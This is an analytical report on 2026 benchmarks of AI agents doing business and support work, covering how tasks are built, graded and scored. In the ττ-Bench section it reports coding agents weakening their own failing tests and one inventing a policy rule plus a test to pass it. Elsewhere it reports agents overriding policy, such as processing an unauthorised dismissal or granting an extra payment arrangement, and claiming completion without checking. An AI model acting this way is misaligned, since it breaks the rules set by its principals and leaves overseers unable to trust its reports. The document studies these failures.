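Panavas and colleagues offer one explanation for all four patterns. They argue that agents treat a handbook as one more source of information, not as a standing authority over every action, and that its influence fades as the work goes on. The dismissal case fits the first claim well, because GPT-5.5 had the rule in view and still obeyed the email. The fading is less certain, because the benchmark never runs the same task with a short handbook and a long one, or with only the relevant clauses, so it can't show that length causes the failures. τ-knowledge did include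 a test of that kind, and most of the failures remained.

In the meantime, the researchers recommend enforcing the most important rules in software. For instance, a program could reject any dismissal ticket that neither of the two named people has authorised. This would protect the company even if the agent misread the handbook, but only for rules that someone has thought to program.

### ττ-Bench: reconstructing the policy from company records

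All three of these benchmarks give the agent rules written for its use. In *ττ-Bench*, which Sierra and Princeton researchers released in September 2026, a coding agent must instead work out a company's support policy from its ordinary records. It must then build a customer-service agent that follows the policy.

The researchers broke the policies of the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains into single facts, such as the amount of a fee. Language models then produced 2,868 records of the kinds in which a business might keep those facts, including handbooks, chat transcripts, email threads, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls. Some of the records contradict each other. In some tasks, 20 to 25 of the facts are missing from the records, and the coding agent can learn them only by questioning a simulated client. For the airline and retail domains, the researchers also replaced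 every value in the policy so that a model couldn't rely on its memory of the public versions.

The finished support agent then serves simulated customers in tasks that the coding agent has never seen. Each conversation passes or fails much as in τ-bench. The support agent must also stay within a budget for running costs, and the score is

S = max(0, average pass rate − p), where p = max(0, average cost ÷ budget − 1)

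An agent that costs 20% more than the budget loses 20 percentage points. One coding agent submitted its work even though its tests showed a quality score of 0.49 at three times the budget, and it scored zero.

| Domain | Tasks | Facts in the policy | Claude Opus 5 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% | 82.3% |
| Retail | 6 | 119 | 72.8% | 84.0% |
| Banking | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% | 79.8% |
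| All four domains, including telecom | 53 | | 23.9% | 82.2% |

Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code program, had the best overall score. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, two thirds of which are in banking. If the four domains counted equally, the model would score about 46%. One of the benchmark's designers, who already knew the correct policy, built the expert reference agents with a model's help. Their result shows that a good agent is possible within the budget, but it doesn't show whether a professional given the same records would build one.

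The banking failures came largely from coding agents not reading enough of the bank's files. In the tasks with the whole collection of about 1,700 files, each coding agent opened fewer than 80 and otherwise relied on keyword searches. Keyword search works well in code, where a function's name recurs wherever it is used, but a rule in ordinary documents can appear in any transcript, in words the agent didn't search for. The support agents built this way passed about 1% of their conversations. When a customer asked one of them to recommend a credit card, it replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

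The coding agents seldom asked the client questions either, and submitted their work after four at most. One searched three times for a memo about a minimum deposit, decided that the gap was part of the task and gave up. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked. Support agents averaged 0.16 when the coding agent had asked no questions and 0.50 when it had asked four or more. Some of that difference may reflect easier tasks or better models, and each model built only one agent per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

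A few coding agents ended up with tests that didn't reveal the gaps. In six runs, the agent weakened its own tests when they failed instead of repairing the support agent. In another run, the agent couldn't find a document that the company's records mentioned, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it, and adjusted the support agent until it passed.

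## May 2026: how TOBench builds and grades tasks

Benchmarks with long rulebooks consist mostly of text, and most picture benchmarks have no company rules. TOBench, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, combines rules and pictures. The agent plays a professional role, receives a short list of domain rules, and works from photographs, recordings and office files.

TOBench has 100 tasks. Of these, 67 are customer-service tasks in fields such as e-commerce, insurance, medicine, travel and government services, and the other 33 involve creating content such as advertisements and social media posts. The published scores imply that the customer-service category has 29 easy, 28 medium and 10 hard tasks, so each hard task changes the category's hard-task score by 10 percentage points.

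The customer-service category covers more than helping customers with problems. Of the six customer-service tasks the paper describes in detail, only the complaint about a food courier, mentioned in the first section, comes from a customer with a problem. In two of the others, a rental agent wants signatures placed on an image of a lease, and a software instructor wants a written tutorial made from a video. The six are not a random sample, but they suggest that much of the benchmark tests office work for clients and colleagues.

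TOBench has 324 tools on 27 MCP servers, but each task gives the agent only the relevant servers. Liu and colleagues started from the tools of Toolathlon, the benchmark Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025). They kept its tools for browsing, searching and editing office files, and added others for speech, video and images. More than a third of the tools edit Word, PowerPoint or Excel files. They also reworked many of the community-made servers to return tidier output and more helpful error messages, so their tools are probably easier to use than the originals.

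TOBench includes two servers built for the benchmark. One generates images. The other crops, pixelates and watermarks pictures, and can turn a slide, spreadsheet or document into an image so the agent can see how it looks.

Another server, derived from Microsoft's Playwright MCP, controls a web browser. According to the description in aj47's *Playwright MCP*, a copy of Microsoft's project, the server uses a page's accessibility tree, the structured outline that browsers provide for screen readers. As with browser-use, the agent never has to work out a button's position from a screenshot. The visual difficulty in TOBench comes mainly from the files supplied with a task and those the agent produces.

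### From 600 candidates to 100 tasks

A language model wrote the first drafts. For each of 20 subcategories, it received the list of available tools and proposed ten scenarios, about 200 in all. Each scenario paired a user's need with a suitable role for the agent. The prompt called for situations where pictures or recordings would come up naturally, and for work that the tools could do. It also favored using images over long videos unless the timing of events mattered. Using images made the tasks cheaper to run.

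The model then turned each scenario into an easy, a medium and a hard task, producing about 600 candidate tasks. Harder tasks have more requirements, vaguer requests or longer workflows. The requests had to sound natural and could not name any tools, so the agent has to choose the tools itself. Finally, the model looked for drafts that were incomplete or that the tools could not support, and revised them.

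Two doctoral students spent about a month gathering cases and their accompanying files. They discarded about two thirds of the cases because they were unrealistic, offered too little evidence or lacked suitable files, and kept about 200. The final benchmark has only half that number because some of the MCP tools were too unreliable for an agent to complete the task.

This last cut makes the test fairer, since nobody can finish a job with a broken tool. But tools also break in real companies, and a support agent has to notice the failure and either work around it or tell the customer. TOBench probably contains fewer of these failures than a real workplace.

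The prompt also asked for simple rules that are easy to verify and don't depend on specialist knowledge. The paper describes seven tasks in detail, six from customer service and one from the creative category, and each has between two and seven rules. Many rules concern format. For example, the wedding budget described in the first section must be on a single worksheet named "budget". Others limit what the agent may conclude. In the courier case, it may recommend a fine only if the video clearly shows misconduct that harmed the customer. If the video shows a dispute but no clear malice, the agent should suggest further investigation, a warning or training.

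Simple rules make grading easier, but they leave out much of what makes company policies difficult. In HANDBOOK.md, agents had to find the relevant clause in a long manual and decide whether an executive's email could override it. In TOBench, all the rules are in the agent's instructions from the start, and those in the published examples seldom conflict. The preference for simple rules also excludes decisions that need professional judgment, such as whether an unusual medical treatment qualifies for insurance cover.

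### A welcome slide for a hotel guest

In one customer-service task, the user is the general manager of a hotel, Nebula Heights Resort. Leo, a guest who loves space, arrives on his tenth birthday. The manager wants an image of Leo as an astronaut on the moon, based on a photograph from his parents, and a PowerPoint slide for the television in his room. The slide needs the title "Space Explorer", a birthday greeting, the new image and the hotel's logo.

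In the paper's notation, the agent receives an instruction package, I = (u, r, d, x). Here u is the manager's request and r is the agent's role, "Creative Experience Designer". The input assets, x, are Leo's photograph, the logo and a slide template.

The domain rules, d, are as follows:

1. Review the template first and follow its layout. Afterwards, check that the finished slide is consistent and attractive, and adjust it if necessary.
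2. If the generated image does not match the request, generate it again.
3. Set the title in 32-point type and the greeting in 24-point type. Put the logo at the bottom, where it should not attract too much attention.

Only the agent sees these rules. The simulated user knows the manager's identity and request, but cannot remind the agent about the type sizes. Real customers seldom know a company's internal standards either. Hiding the rules from the user matters little so far, because the released tasks are all single-turn.

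#### What the agent did

The paper includes the full record of one run, which failed. The agent opened the photograph and the logo, then looked up the template with a tool that returned a list of layouts rather than a picture. It then generated the astronaut image, opened it, and confirmed that it showed the spacesuit, the moon, the spaceship and the starry sky. If the image had been wrong, the second rule would have required another attempt.

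Next, the agent opened a copy of the template and added a title, a greeting, the image and the logo. It used the right type sizes and saved the file under the right name. But it put the title in a new text box and left the template's title box unchanged. When the agent later extracted the slide's text, the tool returned the template's sample text, "Welcome Title". Another tool counted eight objects on the slide, the template's four plus the four additions. The agent still concluded that the presentation looked good, confirmed that the files were in the folder and declared the task complete.

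The agent never looked at the finished slide. Liu and colleagues report that the slide had overlapping elements and formatting errors. The agent's tool calls also placed the top of the logo 7.5 units from the top of the slide. If those units are inches and the template has PowerPoint's usual height of 7.5 inches, the logo is entirely below the visible area.

A careful agent would have exported the slide as an image, seen the leftover title, moved its text into the template's boxes and repositioned the logo. It would then have exported the slide again to check the result, because moving one object can cover another. Liu and colleagues call this cycle closed-loop multimodal verification and consider it the benchmark's central idea. The first rule required such a check, and the agent's general instructions also said that carrying out tool calls is not enough.

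#### The formal definition

Because the agent must act, inspect the result and revise it, the paper defines a task as an eight-part object, h = (I, E, S, A, O, T, C, V), which includes more than the instructions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| I | Instruction package | The request, role, rules and files |
| E | Environment | Servers for slides, images and files |
| S | Possible states | For example, the slide before and after the agent adds the logo |
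| A | Possible actions | Tool calls and messages |
| O | Possible observations | Tool replies, text and rendered images |
| T | Transition rule | What each action changes and returns |
| C | Criteria | What the finished work must satisfy |
| V | Verifier | The program that checks the criteria |

The state sₜ at turn t has four parts: the internal state of the tools, the files in the workspace, anything outside that the tools can reach, and the history of the run. When the agent takes an action aₜ, the task moves to a new state and the agent receives an observation:

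(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ T(sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the result can vary. For instance, two identical requests for an astronaut image may produce different pictures, and a weather service may give a different answer an hour later. In this notation, the slide's appearance is an observation that the agent gets only through the action of rendering the slide. The agent in the failed run never rendered it.

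### Three kinds of criteria

Each TOBench task has its own criteria and grading program. The researchers generate a draft list of criteria from the task's request, role, rules and expected files, then review it by hand for omissions, duplicates and requirements that nothing in the task supports. They also generate the grading program and audit it before use.

The criteria are of three kinds. The hotel examples in this table are illustrations, not the benchmark's own list.

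| Kind of criterion | How the verifier checks it | Possible example from the hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A program reads the files | The slide has the right file name and the title is in 32-point type |
| Model-judged | A vision-language model examines the rendered work | Leo is wearing a spacesuit and nothing on the slide overlaps |
| Tool or result | A program reads the log of tool calls or repeats a query | The agent consulted the template before designing the slide |

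In the failed run, the agent got the file names, wording and font sizes right, but the slide was still unusable. A program that checked only those things would have missed the problem. A program could also have searched for the leftover words "Welcome Title", but only if its author had foreseen that mistake, whereas a model that looks at the slide can notice problems nobody predicted.

Toolathlon grades each of its 108 tasks with a handwritten program that checks the end state, and it uses no model judge. Li and colleagues argue that this is far more reliable and reproducible than model grading. The method suits their tasks. In one, the agent finds overdue support tickets in a database, reads the procedure in a PDF manual, and emails the managers and customers. A program can easily check who received an email, but it would be hard to write one that decides whether a hotel logo is too eye-catching.

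TOBench's scores therefore carry some risk of judge error. In their code repository, Liu and colleagues instruct testers to use a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as both the judge and the simulated user, and not to replace it. Using the same judge throughout makes scores easier to compare, but Gemini 3 Pro is also one of the models tested, so it grades its own work.

The tool and result criteria catch an agent that states a plausible fact without looking it up. If a task depends on facts that change, such as today's weather or a share price, the verifier can repeat the query instead of relying on a stored answer. Liu and colleagues advise testers to grade such runs soon after they finish, because a correct answer might look wrong if the facts change before the verifier checks it.

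### Every check must pass

TOBench uses the same all-or-nothing rule as CRM-Agent-Bench. The score Sᵢ for task i is the product of its pass (1) and fail (0) results, and the benchmark score is the average over all N tasks:

Accuracy = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Under this rule, even an agent that seldom makes mistakes can fail many tasks. If a task has ten independent checks and the agent passes each 95% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases.

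| Chance of passing each check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Ten checks per task is realistic, since HANDBOOK.md has about 13. To complete 90% of ten-check tasks, an agent would have to pass each check about 99% of the time.

The 60% figure assumes that the checks fail independently. Without that assumption, the success rate for ten checks that each fail 5% of the time could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It would be 50% if no two checks failed in the same run, because the failure rates would add up, and 95% if all ten always failed together. One mistake often causes several failures, as it did in SaaS-Bench, so 60% is probably too low for most real tasks with these pass rates.

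Verifier errors compound in the same way. If each of ten checks wrongly rejected good work 2% of the time, again independently, a flawless agent would score only about 82%. People scored 94% on TOBench, so the verifier can't wrongly reject human work that often.

#### The case for strict grading

Leo's slide might satisfy most of its criteria, but the hotel could not show it to him. Partial credit can even reward work that leaves things worse than before. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must remove an outdated entry from a to-do list and add the correct one. If it only adds the new entry, it has done part of the work, but the list now contains two conflicting instructions.

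An average score can also hide a serious breach. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants on 100 everyday tasks, with separate criteria for correctness and safety. For example, an agent must not disclose private information when it replies to an email. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed at least one safety criterion. An agent that wrote an excellent reply but disclosed private information would keep most of its marks under partial credit.

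The true share may be lower than 11.2%, because ShellBench's model judge seems too severe on safety. People rechecked 17 of its failing verdicts on safety criteria and confirmed only 10. Even so, the result supports strict grading, at least for the criteria that protect people from harm.

#### What strict grading hides

An agent can score 0 for doing nothing or for making one small mistake. In the wedding task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 because it counted 28 chairs instead of 27, which made the budget $5 too high.

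One ShellBench task shows how misleading this can be. The agent must choose a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and travel times, and name the files that support the choice. Out of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. The user had asked for the file names, so the agents did make a mistake, but someone who saw only the 26% pass rate would probably conclude that they were bad at choosing restaurants.

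Near misses are common in other fields too. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests based on scientific work, agents passed an average of 52–66% of the checks on tasks they failed. *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents on phone apps with about eight criteria per task, reports that the strongest agents met most criteria even on tasks they failed.

The choice of score can also change which model comes first. ClawForge reports both kinds for the same runs, and these are the results for two of its seven models:

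| Model | Tasks with every check passed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% (first) | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% (fourth) | 0.82 (first) |

A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised has reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which finished more jobs. If employees will check and complete every job anyway, GPT-5.3-Codex might save them more work, since it earned more partial credit. But the difference is small, and partial credit doesn't measure how long the remaining repairs would take.

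*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, grades between these extremes. It separates critical criteria from non-critical ones and limits the total penalty for non-critical failures to 0.3. For Leo's slide, the greeting would presumably be critical and the exact size of the logo would not. This seems closer to how a hotel manager would judge the work, but somebody has to decide in advance which criteria are critical, a decision TOBench avoids by treating them all as essential.

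TOBench could also report the share of criteria passed alongside its strict score, since its verifier already records a 1 or a 0 for each criterion. Researchers can sometimes recover this information for other benchmarks. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to build a detailed checklist after the fact from a task's instructions, its existing verifier and records of past runs.

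## What the TOBench results show

Liu and colleagues published results for 18 models in May 2026. Agents used structured tools and had at most 100 turns per task. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus did best, completing 41 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus completed 32 each. The paper reports a human score of 94%.

The paper reports percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks in each category. Each percentage should correspond to a whole number of tasks, so readers can work out the counts. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus's 65.52% on easy customer-service tasks is 19 of 29.

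| Model | All tasks (100) | Customer service (67) | Content creation (33) | Hard customer service (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41 | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 32 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
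| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-Plus completed 40% of the customer-service tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31%. Kimi K2.5 matched Qwen3.5-Plus on these tasks. It ranked lower overall only because it completed 4 content-creation tasks, compared with 14 for Qwen3.5-Plus, so the overall ranking doesn't help a company choose between the two for support work.

Models did much worse on hard customer-service tasks than on easy ones. The best result on the easy tasks was about 66%, but no model passed more than two of the ten hard ones. Together, the 18 models passed hard tasks only ten times in nearly 180 attempts.

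### The human score

Neither the paper nor Liu and colleagues' leaderboard explains how the researchers obtained the 94%. Neither states how many people took part, whether these people had helped write the tasks, how long they had, or what software they used.

If people used ordinary office programs, part of their advantage over agents came from the interface. A person who makes the hotel's welcome slide in PowerPoint sees it throughout and can easily notice an overlapping picture or a leftover title, but an agent sees the slide only if it renders it.

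The gap of 53 percentage points is still far too large to be due to chance, since its standard error with 100 tasks is about 5.5 points. It is reasonable to conclude that the tasks were feasible and that agents did much worse than capable people, but the 94% does not measure how well a typical support worker would do.

### Which differences between models are meaningful

The benchmark has only ten hard customer-service tasks, too few to measure individual models reliably. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each hard task would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. Qwen3.5-Plus passed none and Claude Opus 4.6 passed two, but this is weak evidence that Qwen3.5-Plus is worse at hard tasks.

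The nine-point overall lead of Qwen3.5-Plus over Claude Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly −4 to 22 points, so it includes no difference at all.

That calculation doesn't account for both models having attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the published table doesn't show which tasks each model passed. If Claude Opus 4.6 passed x tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus failed, then Qwen3.5-Plus passed x + 9 that Claude Opus 4.6 failed. Under McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, the lead would be significant at the 5% level only if x were 4 or less, meaning that Qwen3.5-Plus passed at least 28 of the 32 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. That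 much overlap seems unlikely, given how often leading models passed different tasks in AutomationBench.

In three model families, the newer model scored lower than the older one. Qwen3.6-Plus scored lower than Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro lower than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 lower than GPT-5. The newer models may really be worse at this work, but chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

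#### Errors in the published table

Claude Haiku 4.5's percentages don't fit the columns they appear in. The table gives it 41.03% on easy customer-service tasks, which would be 11.9 of 29 tasks. The two categories have 39 easy tasks combined, and 41.03% fits 16 of those. The next two figures likewise fit the medium and hard tasks from both categories combined, and the three under "Intelligent Creation" fit the customer-service tasks. The most likely explanation is that someone entered the figures in the wrong columns.

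Read this way, the row adds up to the 27% reported for Claude Haiku 4.5 and shows that it completed 23 of the 67 customer-service tasks. That is two more than Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and much more expensive model from the same company. The table above uses these corrected figures.

GPT-5's score of 26.8% fits 26 of 97 tasks, and GPT-4o's 6.12% fits 6 of 98, so a few runs seem to be missing. Counting them as failures would lower each score by less than one point.

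#### One run per task

The paper reports no repeated runs, and its whole-number counts are consistent with a single result per task. Readers therefore cannot calculate pass^k or know whether Qwen3.5-Plus would complete the same 41 tasks again. Cost probably did not prevent repeated runs. At the paper's average prices, one pass through the benchmark cost about $17 for Qwen3.5-Plus and $237 for Claude Opus 4.6, and took between three and eight hours.

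Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the published scores include any reruns. In their code repository, they tell testers to rerun selected tasks if some are "abnormal/failed" and then update the results. Rerunning a task after a server crash is fair, but rerunning one because the agent did it badly gives the agent a second chance that a customer might not give it. If an agent had a 32% chance of passing each task, one retry of each failure would raise its score to about 54% (1 − 0.68²). The real gain would be smaller, because agents fail some tasks almost every time.

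### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 20 subcategories:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Wrong or invented tools, missing steps, poor planning | Reading a PDF with a tool for plain text |
| Tool parameter | The right tool with wrong, missing or invented values | Requesting a page beyond the end of a PDF |
| Multimodal | Misreading or inventing what a file shows | Taking the wrong amount from an invoice |
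| Self-verification | No check of the result, or one that can't reveal the fault | Confirming that a picture exists without opening it |
| Non-agent | Faults in tools or services, system limits, and false alarms in the analysis | An outside service is down |

The researchers chart each model's error counts but don't give category totals in the text. According to their summary, tool and parameter errors were the most widespread. Stronger models made fewer of them, and their remaining errors were mostly multimodal or due to missing checks. This is consistent with the MM-ToolSandBox results, where a strong model failed most often by getting facts wrong and a small one by leaving tasks unfinished.

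Tool errors may not have caused the most failures. An agent can make a bad tool call, receive an error message, correct the call and then fail for another reason. The false alarms in the last category include successful replies that contain the word "error", so the analysis apparently relied in part on error messages, which a misread photograph doesn't produce.

The paper describes the sorting of failed runs as manual, but Liu and colleagues' repository includes a program that sends them to Gemini 3 Pro to classify. Perhaps people designed the categories and the model applied them. If so, Gemini 3 Pro classified its own failures as well as grading its own work.

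#### Looking at too little of a video

Most of the cases the paper describes in detail are multimodal failures. In one, a courier complaint, MiniMax M2.5 looked at stills taken about ten seconds apart. It missed the courier throwing the food and arguing over a tip, and reported no evidence of aggressive behavior.

The rules forbid the agent to infer anything the video doesn't clearly show, but the agent applied that rule to a handful of pictures instead of the whole video. Such a report could look responsible to a supervisor because of the rule, but it could have led to a customer with a valid complaint losing compensation.

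GPT-4o looked at even less in a content-creation task about a bug in Minecraft. It had to find the moment when items were duplicated and save frames from that moment and from two seconds before and after it. It exported nine frames, opened only the first, and invented the time of the bug and the steps to reproduce it. It also gave the report the wrong file name. The paper classifies this as multimodal hallucination, but "skipped work" describes it at least as well, because the agent had barely looked at the evidence.

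#### Matching speech to pictures

In another task, a courier supplies a video in which he gives three reasons not to work for Uber Eats, and asks for an Instagram caption. The agent must also save the frame that shows his working hours while he discusses the first reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed the speech and exported 42 frames, one per second. It then saved the frame at 40 seconds, an outdoor scene, although he discusses the first reason near the start of the video.

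The agent failed in a similar way on the software tutorial, where it had to divide a 46-second video into "Data Preparation" and "Code Example" and save a supporting frame for each. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the transcript and the video, which led the agent to save the wrong frames as evidence.

The tools may have contributed to both failures. The transcript excerpts in the paper have no time codes, so the agent had to estimate when each sentence was spoken. But the tutorial agent also read the pictures inconsistently. It first described the opening frame as showing files called "data.csv" and "Untitled.ipynb", and later "animals.csv" and "Jupyter Notebook.ipynb". It used "animals.csv" in the finished tutorial.

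#### Checking without noticing the fault

The tutorial's rules required the agent to check its two screenshots. It opened both, decided they looked good and finished. But the agent that made Leo's welcome slide checked only the extracted text and the list of files, which counts as pseudo-verification in the taxonomy.

These two failures need different remedies. The harness could require an agent to render every slide before finishing, which would at least give it a chance to see a misplaced logo. A second look at the pictures would not have helped the tutorial agent unless it also read them more accurately.

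From turn 5 to turn 40, Qwen3.5-Plus adjusted the position and size of two signatures on a lease and still did not place them correctly. In the final image, both signatures are too large. The landlord's covers printed labels, and the tenant's is far from its line and hides part of the footer. Closed-loop verification depends on the agent being able to judge where things are on the page.

#### No category for broken rules

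In the lease run, the agent broke the domain rules on signature size and placement and the rule against covering the labels. The paper classifies this as a problem of spatial understanding, which is probably right, since the agent seems to have been trying to comply. In the hotel run, the agent skipped a required check, which fits under self-verification.

But the taxonomy has no category for an agent that reads a rule correctly and disregards it, as GPT-5.5 did in HANDBOOK.md when it processed an unauthorised dismissal. TOBench gives every agent domain rules, but its published results don't show how often agents broke them. The verifier's records could help researchers measure this if they marked which checks come from a rule and which come from the customer's request.

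### Effort, cost and success

The paper reports average tool calls, tokens and cost per task. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task.

| Model | Success | Tool calls | Tokens | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41% | 25.0 | 559,000 | $0.17 | $0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 28.2 | 330,000 | $2.37 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 18.0 | 1,301,000 | $2.62 | $8.19 |
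| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 25.0 | 668,000 | $0.41 | $1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 22.9 | 244,000 | $0.27 | $1.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 22.5 | 605,000 | $0.21 | $3.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 18 times as much per completed task as Qwen3.5-Plus. This comparison excludes the cost of finding and repairing failures, which would probably cost a real company far more than the tokens.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's cost and its accuracy are clearly not linked. The same is true of token use and accuracy. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, used about 606,000 tokens per task and completed none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used less than half as many and completed 27.

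The number of tool calls is more closely related to success, with a correlation of about 0.85 between average calls and score across all 18 models. The six models that averaged fewer than 13 calls all scored below 10%, presumably in part because they stopped before doing the necessary work. Among the ten models that scored above 20%, however, the correlation is only about 0.26. Models seem to need a minimum number of calls to succeed, but additional calls may be useful checks or futile repairs like those to the lease.

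A count of calls is also a crude measure of effort. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which tested 27 models on 191 multimodal tasks, points out that an agent auditing an expense claim may reach the right decision either by inspecting several receipts together or by repeatedly switching between reading and calculating. The benchmark therefore tracks which facts an agent has established as well as how many calls it made.

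Comparing models can't show whether more effort would help any one of them, because they differ in many other ways. Artificial Analysis found that the number of turns varied nearly threefold between models in ITBench-AA, a test of IT operations, and that longer runs were not more accurate. But when Ma and colleagues varied only the reasoning setting of GPT-5.4 in MM-ToolSandBox, its success rate rose from 29.1% with no extended reasoning to 36.1% at the medium setting and 41.5% at the highest. TOBench has no equivalent experiment, so its results don't rule out a similar benefit.

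### No published scores for later models

No TOBench scores for models released after May 2026 appear to have been published by early December. The 41% therefore reflects what agents could do that spring, and the best current models would probably score considerably higher.

Scores on a similar benchmark, WildClawBench, have risen quickly. Alibaba's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports that on the tasks involving images, video or audio, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 71.0 in September, compared with 34.5 for the earlier Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Neither is the Qwen3.5-Plus model that led TOBench, and the two benchmarks differ in tasks and grading, so the increase can't be used to estimate a TOBench score.

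## August to October 2026: repeated runs and checks for unwanted changes

Unlike TOBench, ThinkingBox (August 2026) and CRM-Agent-Bench (October 2026) report repeated runs of each task. Both also check, in different ways, whether the agent changed records it should have left alone. Neither includes visual inputs; the customer sends text, and the agent uses structured tools.

### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 attempts each

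Li and colleagues, a team largely from Microsoft, built ThinkingBox to run agents repeatedly on business tasks. Its benchmark has 98 tasks from an online shop, 104 from a hotel chain and 100 from a car insurer. The other 205 tasks, about 40% of the total, serve staff rather than customers, with 104 on IT support at a bank and 101 on IT and personnel requests at a consulting firm.

The tasks follow patterns found in confidential support cases, but the researchers invented all the people and records. The agent has the full policy from the start. Policies range from about 900 words for the shop to 3,700 for the hotels.

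#### How an attempt runs

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* works through a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and a support ticket is open. The guest gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. The agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved.

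Before each attempt, ThinkingBox starts new copies of the tool programs and loads the original records into them. When the conversation ends, it collects the final records, tests them and shuts the programs down. Simultaneous attempts use separate copies.

The grading program compares the entire final database with the expected one by using a hash, a short code that is calculated from the data and changes if any value changes. The agent can therefore take any valid route, such as looking up the ticket before the booking or retrying a failed search. But the run fails if the agent opens a second ticket or alters another guest's reservation.

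A model judge also checks whether the agent told the guest that the quiet room was subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a check. In the other 477, an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the customer and still pass. As in τ-bench, each task needs a single correct end state, so the researchers left out work that staff could reasonably resolve in several ways.

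#### A clean ending with the wrong records

In one car-insurance run, a customer named Maria Rodriguez asks for more time to pay $210 that is seven days overdue. The agent confirms her identity and looks up her payment history, which shows two special arrangements in the past 12 months, the maximum for a customer at her level. The agent notes the two arrangements in a support ticket, then grants a third with a new due date of 15 October. It marks the ticket as solved and tells her that her account now shows three arrangements.

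Every tool call that changed a record succeeded, and the final message described the changes accurately. The run failed because the expected records contain no third arrangement. As with the $7,500 expense in HANDBOOK.md, the agent found the decisive fact but acted against it.

An agent can also fail by doing too little. In a shop task, Sarah Martinez asks for an update on her ticket about a missing parcel. The agent finds the ticket and correctly tells her it is open, and she thanks it. But the shop's policy requires staff to put such a ticket on hold while the carrier investigates, and the agent leaves it open.

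Such failures are easy to miss without checking the records. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error.

The database comparison found wrong values in 78% of the failed runs, unwanted additions or changes in 43%, and missing changes in 25%. These groups overlap, so the 43% isn't the share of failures that a check ignoring unwanted additions or changes would have missed. The paper doesn't report how many runs failed only because of an unwanted addition or change.

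The paper also sorts failures by what went wrong during the run, and attributes 80% of them on average to tool errors or failed searches from which the agent did not recover. That figure probably overstates the role of tools, because the paper assigns a run with several problems to this category first. Tool errors also occur in successful runs. In one membership upgrade, a tool returned an error because the customer was not yet a member.

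### What 20 attempts reveal

Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3, the strongest open model that the researchers had not trained themselves, had a pass@1 of 57.37% and a reported pass^20 of 17.60%. Both figures for each model come from a single set of 10,140 runs.

Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰). Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks that it nearly always passes, as GPT-4o's were on τ-bench.

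The paper's counts make this visible:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks passed in some attempts | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16.2%) | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 (20.1%) | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 129 | 147 |
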